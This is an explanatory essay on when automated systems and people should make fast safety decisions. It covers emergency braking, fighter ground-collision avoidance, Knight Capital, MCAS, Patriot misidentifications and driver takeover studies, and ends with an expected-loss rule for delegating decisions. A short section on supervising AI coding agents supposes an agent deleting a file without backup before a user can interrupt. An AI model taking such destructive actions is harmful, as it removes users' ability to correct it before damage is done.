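Most of the machines that people already trust with fast decisions do only one thing, unlike driverless taxis, which have to deal with whatever happens on a street, including power cuts. A circuit breaker cuts the current when it rises too high. An airbag's controller determines within a few hundredths of a second whether a crash is bad enough to inflate the bag, long before a driver could decide anything. Some narrow systems have saved many lives, while others have killed people or ruined the company that ran them. The outcome depended mostly on what information each system needed and what it did when it was wrong.

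### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. A simple version relies on the *time to collision*, which is the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. For a stationary obstacle, the last moment to brake therefore comes when:

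time to collision = v / 2a

With the braking assumed on the residential street, this is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 100 km/h. An attentive driver would normally have started braking by then, so a system that waits this long rarely interferes with good driving. A warning has to come earlier, because the driver needs time to respond.

The newest large study of the results is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. Its analysts linked records of 98 million vehicles from the model years 2015 to 2023 to police reports of crashes in 16 states. They didn't know how far each car had driven, so they measured its exposure to traffic by how often other vehicles ran into it from behind, which its own emergency braking shouldn't affect. In its simplest form, the calculation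 is:

reduction = 1 − (S₁/R₁) / (S₀/R₀)

S is the number of cars that rear-ended another vehicle, and R is the number that another vehicle rear-ended. The 1 marks cars with the system and the 0 marks cars without it. If cars with the system rear-end 500 vehicles for every 1,000 times they are rear-ended, and cars without it rear-end 1,000, the reduction is 50 percent. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

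Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with at least moderate injuries and 42 percent for those with serious injuries or deaths. For all crashes, it rose from 46 percent in the oldest cars to 52 percent in the newest. The analysts couldn't tell whether drivers had switched the system on, so a working system may do better than these figures suggest. On the other hand, if needless braking causes others to hit the car from behind, R₁ rises and the system looks better than it is. But even if needless braking raised R₁ by 2 percent, the true reduction would still be about 48 percent.

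The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists is much smaller. Cars with a version of the system designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists had 8.5 percent fewer crashes with people on foot, on bicycles or in wheelchairs. People often enter a car's path from the side and at the last moment, whereas the car in front has usually been there for some time. A system that responds only to what is already in the car's path won't brake for a child hidden behind a parked car, even if a ball has just rolled out.

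Automatic emergency braking also activates when nothing is in the way. Truck drivers have reported braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. In NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks, investigators counted 347 reports of possible false activations. Of these, 24 involved a crash and one a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only five miles per hour. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the US, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The company had received 376 reports and knew of four rear-end crashes, according to Bartlett (2026), in *Hyundai Recalls the Santa Cruz and Tucson Due to Brake Concerns*. These numbers don't give an error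 rate, because many drivers won't report a brief jolt and nobody counts correct activations.

Regulators want the systems to work at higher speeds, which makes false activations harder to avoid. A 2024 US rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains. At that speed the car has to commit to braking about 48 metres before a stationary vehicle, when the driver may still be planning to change lanes. A carmakers' trade group has sued to block the rule, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The group's head has also said that, without substantial changes, the rule would make cars with emergency braking unpredictable and erratic to drive. In November 2026,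 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

### Pulling a fighter aircraft out of a dive

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 pilots from these crashes since late 2014.

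The system knows the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it at any point. Asia Times reports that the system hands back control once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why a system like the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has to predict. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't crashed yet, but it can't brake in time. The car is safe only if v² is at most 2ad, where v is its speed, a is its maximum braking deceleration and d is the distance to the wall. Auto GCAS makes the equivalent check for an aircraft, whatever the cause of the dive, and starts its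 one recovery manoeuvre at the last point where it would still work.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His instructor watched from another aircraft. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, the instructor first told the student to recover at 12,320 feet (3,755 metres), and repeated the order two seconds later at 10,800 feet. Less than two seconds after that, at 8,760 feet, he was making his third call when Auto GCAS took over. By then the aircraft was descending about 300 metres a second. The student came round and helped pull up, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) above the ground.

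To give the pilot two seconds to respond at that rate of descent, a warning would have had to sound 600 metres higher. In ordinary low flying, a warning that early would go off constantly. Older warning systems did, and according to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, pilots often ignore such warnings or switch them off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked avoiding needless interventions above saving the aircraft. That order makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who have switched it off.

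Doing no harm is a still higher priority. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), this means the recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft, or lead to uncontrollable flight, and must leave the pilot able to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues add that the system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

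Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is earlier. Both counts rest on judgements that a crash would otherwise have happened, although in a case like the student's there is little doubt. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests before the system entered service. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate below about 0.2 percent in conditions like those of the tests. But that bound doesn't cover a mountain missing from the map or a position error that nobody simulated.

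### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its October 2013 order fining Knight.

The software split a customer's order, such as one to buy 10,000 shares, into many small ones. A counter recorded how many shares the software had bought, so that it would stop at 10,000. In late July, Knight installed new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without checking whether Power Peg could still read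 it.

At about 8:01 that morning, the company's computers began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, and they had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody had set these emails up as alarms, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill customers' orders repeatedly, turning 212 orders into about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

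The software didn't have a count of the shares it had already traded. Knight's own computers held that number, so the failure had little to do with understanding an open environment. People had 45 minutes to step in, but they spent part of that time making things worse. A cruder limit wouldn't have required anyone to diagnose the problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the trading.

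### MCAS and a single sensor

MCAS was a flight-control function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large. When one sensor showed a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could stop MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switch.

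Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Ethiopia's accident investigators published the following sequence of events in their preliminary report a month later.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Just after take-off, the two angle-of-attack sensors begin to disagree. The left one soon shows 74.5 degrees and the right one about 15. |
| 08:40:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds. |
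| 08:40:20 | The pilots have partly corrected this when MCAS pushes again. |
| 08:40:35 | The first officer suggests cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, and the captain agrees. |
| 08:41:54 | The first officer reports that he can't move the stabiliser by hand. |
| 08:43:11 | The motor is working again, and the pilots briefly use it to raise the nose. |
| 08:43:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down once more. The aircraft dives and crashes within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board. |

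Lion Air flight 610 had crashed near Jakarta the previous October, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that its left sensor read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, mostly over the last six minutes, and the captain repeatedly corrected it until he handed control to the first officer. The day before, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault had cut power to the motor and reached their destination.

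MCAS lacked the information that the nose wasn't high. The second sensor would have shown that something was wrong, but MCAS read only one sensor at a time. The crew of flight 302 decided to cut the power 35 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed less than four minutes after that push. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

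Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors and do nothing if they disagree by too much. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

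On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that a Patriot battery's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew couldn't easily check with anyone who had a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

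On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. Both times, other people on the same side knew the aircraft's identity, but the system did not have that information.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust it. This would have suited an attack by many missiles at once, but there were only nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, compared with 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. If the system had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its roughly 13 alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. With one mistake in 1,000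 flights, the share would have been over 80 percent. The same system's alarms would be far more reliable in a war with thousands of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

### Assurance within a very small domain

John Rushby, a computer scientist who has long worked on proving critical systems safe, thinks that engineers can give strong assurance for some narrow systems but not for the driverless car as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that a car needs an accurate model of its surroundings to drive safely. Trained networks build that model from camera and lidar data. Nobody can inspect such a network well enough to know when it will be wrong, and tests can cover only a tiny part of the situations it may encounter.

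They suggest adding a guard that doesn't use this model. Their example is emergency braking, which can work with a simple sensor such as radar and with control laws that engineers derive from the physics of the vehicle. Engineers can then make a strong case for its safety within a *micro-ODD*, a very small operational design domain such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph (129 km/h). The guard doesn't get harder to check when the main driving software gets more complicated. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that systems of this type can supervise complex flight controllers as well as human pilots.

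Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge several drawbacks. A guard may brake when there is no danger, or when the main software was already planning to steer round the obstacle. It may brake hard where slowing gently a little earlier would have been enough. It does nothing about dangers outside its micro-ODD, and its braking may cause a crash from behind. The false activations in trucks and Hyundais show that guards do sometimes brake when there is no danger, and that their braking can cause crashes from behind.

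Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to add layers of safety systems. Suppose the main software takes an object ahead for a cardboard box and decides to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car violently at the last moment. A separate safety system, trained differently, might detect an unknown object earlier and have the car change lanes. They also propose several emergency systems for different micro-ODDs, with a selector that turns on the right one. The selector would probably have to be a trained network, which brings back some of the problem the emergency systems were meant to avoid. They think this is acceptable because telling a highway from a city street is simple enough.

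A small domain makes it possible to check a rule thoroughly, but the check is reliable only if its assumptions about the inputs are correct. MCAS was a simple rule with a small domain, and it did what its designers had specified, but they wrongly assumed that one sensor, backed up by a quick pilot, was enough. Emergency braking for pedestrians has a similar weakness because it generally relies on trained image recognition to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby's strong case for a radar and some physics doesn't hold for that part of the system.

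### What the successes share

Emergency braking for vehicles ahead and Auto GCAS both need only a few measurements. Each has an action that is nearly always safe, takes control for a few seconds, and stops once the danger has passed. The systems that failed each lacked at least one of these features.

| System | What it has to know | Is there a known safe action? | How long it acts | What limits repetition |
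|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Distance and closing speed | Usually, unless someone is close behind | Seconds | The car slows or stops |
| Auto GCAS | Position, motion and terrain | Yes, levelling the wings and climbing | Seconds | It stops when clear of the ground |
| Knight's software | The order and the shares already traded | Yes, to stop trading | 45 minutes | Nothing, once the counter was lost |
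| MCAS (original) | Angle of attack, flaps and autopilot | Only if the sensor is right | About nine seconds at a time | Nothing |
| Patriot | What is flying and whose it is | No, since firing or waiting could kill | One launch | Not relevant, because one error is enough |

Having a known safe action seems to matter more than the number of cues a system uses. MCAS used about as few cues as emergency braking does, and Knight's software needed only to count, yet both failed. If Auto GCAS pulls up needlessly, the pilot has a few unpleasant seconds and loses the manoeuvre, whereas a needless push from MCAS brings the aircraft closer to the ground. The Patriot crews had no safe default, because a real missile could have killed them while they waited.

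The limit on repetition should apply to the total effect of a system's actions, such as the size of a trading position or the angle of the stabiliser, rather than to how often it acts. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second for as long as the wheels are about to lock. This does no harm because each release undoes the previous squeeze, whereas the effects of Power Peg's trades and MCAS's pushes added up.

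Five cases can suggest this pattern but can't prove it. Their outcomes were known before anyone looked for common features, and with five cases and four features, some pattern will nearly always fit. The failures are famous because they were disasters. Trading programs that lack a working limit but never go wrong don't get investigated, so nobody knows how much the missing limit raises the risk. It may also be that careful organisations build better systems, whatever the features. Knight had no second person check the installation, Boeing misjudged its pilots, and the Patriot battery was missing its communications equipment, while the developers of Auto GCAS had nearly three decades of research behind them.

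A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every automatic function that regulators have approved for airliners. People who didn't know the accident records would score each function on the four features. The researchers would then compare the scores with the accidents per flight hour.

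## Studies of people as the fallback

Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS within about four seconds. Engineers often handle machine error the same way, by keeping a person ready to step in. In automated cars, that person may be the driver, a safety monitor who works for the company, or a remote assistant in another state. Each has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act in time. Studies of people in these roles show that they often can't do this within seconds. Even with more time, they sometimes overrule a machine that was right.

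### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic argument about people as a fallback comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who wrote mainly about industrial plants. A designer who considers the operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are then left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

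Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. An operator who has only watched the process for years may be close to a beginner again. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. They also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

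Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person checking those decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they can't reliably tell which ones are wrong.

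The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training. An operator whose system fails weekly gets about 50 chances a year to practise, while one whose system fails once a decade may get none.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Bainbridge also points out that most of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have. Most people who supervise automated cars today likewise learned to drive ordinary ones, so current studies may overestimate how well future drivers will take over.

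Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have since measured how long drivers need to take back control. *Takeover time* is the time from a takeover request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used simulators, and only five used a real car. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

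Part of that range reflects how much time people had. In the slowest condition, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. When a collision was at most eight seconds away, or the researchers had asked for the fastest possible response, the mean was 2.25 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 31 metres in that time, so on the residential street it would reach the ball, 25 metres away, before the average driver had touched the controls. An attentive person who was already driving would start to slow down after about 0.63 seconds if the danger was immediately obvious.

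The table shows how much various conditions changed the mean takeover time, and how far a car travels in the difference at 50 km/h.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +18 m |
| Having had eyes closed | +1.19 s | +17 m |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +7 m |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | +0.29 s | +4 m |
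| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −14 m |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | −20 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Talking on a phone seems to delay takeover less than holding one. A review of 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) includes an experiment in which a phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds for young drivers in light traffic. But takeover time ends at the driver's first action, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis of the 129 studies did not cover how well people took over.

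Participants took over one second faster the second time than the first, probably because they knew what to expect. A driver on the road may not have had to take over for months, so the first takeover is the better guide to real driving.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. In another experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 42 percent of these drivers would need more than the average time, and one in 20 more than 7.8 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 120 metres in the average time and 216 metres in 7.8 seconds.

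Designers can ask for a takeover earlier, but Liang and colleagues conclude that this helps only up to a point. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The car can also make an early request only for a problem it can detect in advance, such as the end of a motorway, and not for a ball that suddenly appears.

Drivers respond faster in some real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Many of these drivers were probably professionals whose job was to watch the road. If a driver took 1.14 seconds to respond and then braked at full strength, the car would still reach the ball at about 24 km/h.

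### After the driver takes over

The danger can keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars steered and controlled their own speed, while the drivers were supposed to supervise. The researchers excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, leaving 6,206.

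In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. A conflict counted as over once the car stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level, and the typical driver needed about 2.1 seconds to reach that point. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

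This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. If a car closes on another at a constant speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when:

b > c² / s

Here c is the closing speed, s is the gap, and b is how strongly the car is slowing relative to the one ahead. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. For that time to rise, the car has to slow by more than 1.25 metres per second every second relative to the one ahead, and drivers need time to build up that much braking. The recordings also can't show what the system would have done if the driver had left it on.

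In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the drivers started before the system switched off, although typically only by a fraction of a second. But the recordings include only people who took over, so they can't show how often a driver failed to notice a problem.

### Safety monitors in Avride's cars

A company can instead employ someone to watch the road from the driver's seat. Avride, which offers robotaxi rides in Dallas through Uber, did this. In May 2026, US regulators opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving its cars. One crash reportedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) confirms that in every crash the software was driving while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow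 for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

According to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026), only one of the crash reports mentions a monitor trying to intervene. The regulator's document doesn't mention whether any monitor tried. Monitors may have braked without the company recording it, so the lack of reported attempts is weaker evidence than the fact that all 16 cars had a monitor.

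The crashes don't show that the monitors were useless either. If the monitors had prevented nine out of every ten potential crashes, 16 crashes would mean they had prevented another 144, which a list of crashes wouldn't include. To measure how much monitors help, researchers would need records of successful interventions.

Even an attentive monitor has little time to intervene. A car approaching a skip at 50 km/h has to start braking about 32 metres away if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². Until then, a car that has detected the skip behaves like one that hasn't. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², would still stop the car from about 12 metres away. The monitor therefore has about 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing and make it brake hard. The manufacturers' drivers took 1.14 seconds on average to make their first input. A monitor who always stepped in earlier would have more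 time, but would often interrupt a car that was about to brake anyway.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Remote assistants usually help cars that have stopped, so they should have more time. A case in Austin, Texas, shows that time isn't always enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

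At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but there was no crash.

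The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events and has not yet determined a probable cause. It doesn't say what the assistant could see, so we can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the signals, had a poor view, or misunderstood the question.

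The software had correctly stopped, and the person's answer led it to pass the bus. In most of Waymo's other school-bus violations, by contrast, the known problem was in the software. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally that morning, so a person at the wheel might not have done better.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "no" could mean that either one is false. Two separate questions would have made a mistake easier to detect, because an assistant's answer that the vehicle was not a school bus would have conflicted with the car's camera data.

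### People and AI deciding together

One wrong answer can't show whether people usually improve a machine's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

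The researchers compared results using *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Person and AI together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
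| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with the AI's help than alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Results varied widely between experiments. Many tasks had little in common with driving, so the results don't apply directly to people monitoring automated cars.

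Two tasks from the same set of experiments show how the result of combining people and AI depends on which is better alone. In classifying images of birds, people got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

We can compare these results with those of an ideal judge who always knows whether to trust the person or the AI, and so fails only when both are wrong. If the two make mistakes independently, that happens for birds in 0.19 × 0.27, or 5 percent, of cases, so the judge would get 95 percent of birds and, by the same calculation, 88 percent of hotel reviews right. Combining the two could have improved accuracy a lot in both tasks, but people achieved most of the possible gain only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are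 better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

A simple formula shows why a person can make an accurate machine worse. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the person corrects a share c of those errors but overrules a share f of the machine's correct decisions, the share of wrong decisions becomes:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the person corrects 90 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules one correct decision in 1,000. If the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, the person reduces them to about 11. If it makes only one, the person raises the number to about 1.1. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, though. If the person's mistakes only cause needless stops while the machine's would injure someone, the person is still worth having.

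*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software updates automatically, found a similar pattern, but it is by the same group and so is not an independent replication. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

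The experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used. Most of the studies didn't tell participants whether their decisions were right. In those that did, the combined results of people and AI were somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people develop sound intuitions only with practice and clear feedback. A safety monitor rarely gets such feedback, because someone who steps in can't see whether the car would have braked by itself.

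### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Outside experiments, people choose how closely to supervise a machine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can let it act without asking.

New users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. So experienced users rely less on approving each action and more on stepping in when something looks wrong, which is a move from approval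 towards a veto on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale.

The figures don't show whether this makes their supervision better. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. An interruption may correct a mistake or simply add an instruction the user forgot. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the study, the median turn lasts 45 seconds. That is long enough to read and respond, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file with no backup.

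People who do review requests approve nearly all of them, 93 percent according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. This could mean that people click without reading, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A careful user might refuse that one and six harmless ones that looked suspicious. A careless user who refused seven at random would approve the harmful one 93 percent of the time. Both users would approve 93 percent of requests, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stop.

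### When people do help

The evidence against relying on people as a fallback is strongest when they have only seconds to act. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The Lion Air crew who flew with the faulty sensor the day before the crash had time to find a response that worked. A remote assistant helping a stationary car and a programmer reading a proposed change can also check again before deciding.

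Time helps only if the person knows, or can find out, something that the machine doesn't. The Patriot crew had about a minute before firing at the Tornado, but couldn't easily find out whose aircraft it was. Drivers may often have better information than the car. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In 30 percent of them, that vehicle was visible on video, but the car's recorded data left it out, showed it late, or didn't match it. The data don't show which part of the system was at fault, but a driver looking through the windscreen could have seen the vehicle.

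*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI in research, recommends asking whether the person or the machine is more competent at each task, and which has information the other lacks. It also suggests considering when the two should judge independently before sharing their answers. A person who has already seen the machine's answer may repeat its mistake.

The person also has to know exactly what to decide. A remote assistant can answer "Is the stop arm out?" from a clear video, but to answer "Is it safe to go?" the assistant has to guess what the car has already taken into account. The Austin question was more specific than the second question, but it still combined two facts. If the car had needed more than a single "No" to outweigh the flashing lights, it could have stayed where it was, with a short delay.

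## Working out which decisions to hand over

Waiting would have delayed the Waymo in Austin by about a minute, while moving put children at risk. Anyone thinking of delegating a decision can similarly estimate the average loss from each way of making it, including losses from mistakes, and choose the way with the smallest loss.

### The expected-loss rule

In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should give no answer. This *reject option* applies to any machine that can pass a case on.

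Suppose a bank's software has to judge whether a run of card payments is genuine. A wrong judgement costs $200 on average, whether it lets a thief carry on or blocks an honest customer. An analyst can review the case instead, which costs $3 in wages and $1 in delay, but the analyst is wrong 2 percent of the time. If e is the software's chance of error, letting it decide alone costs 200e dollars on average. A review costs an average of 3 + 1 + 0.02 × 200, or $8. The software should therefore decide alone when 200e is less than 8, or e is below 4 percent.

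In general, if L is the cost of an error, r the cost of a review, d the cost of the delay and h the reviewer's chance of error, the software should decide alone when:

eL < r + d + hL, or e < h + (r + d)/L

If a thief may be emptying the account while the analyst looks, the delay might cost $60, which brings the cost of a review to $67 and raises the limit to 33.5 percent. Software that is wrong a quarter of the time should then decide alone, because a review would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

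The limit never falls below the reviewer's own error rate, however much an error costs. If an error cost $200,000 and the delay $1, the limit would be 2.002 percent. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a human check, which helps only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine.

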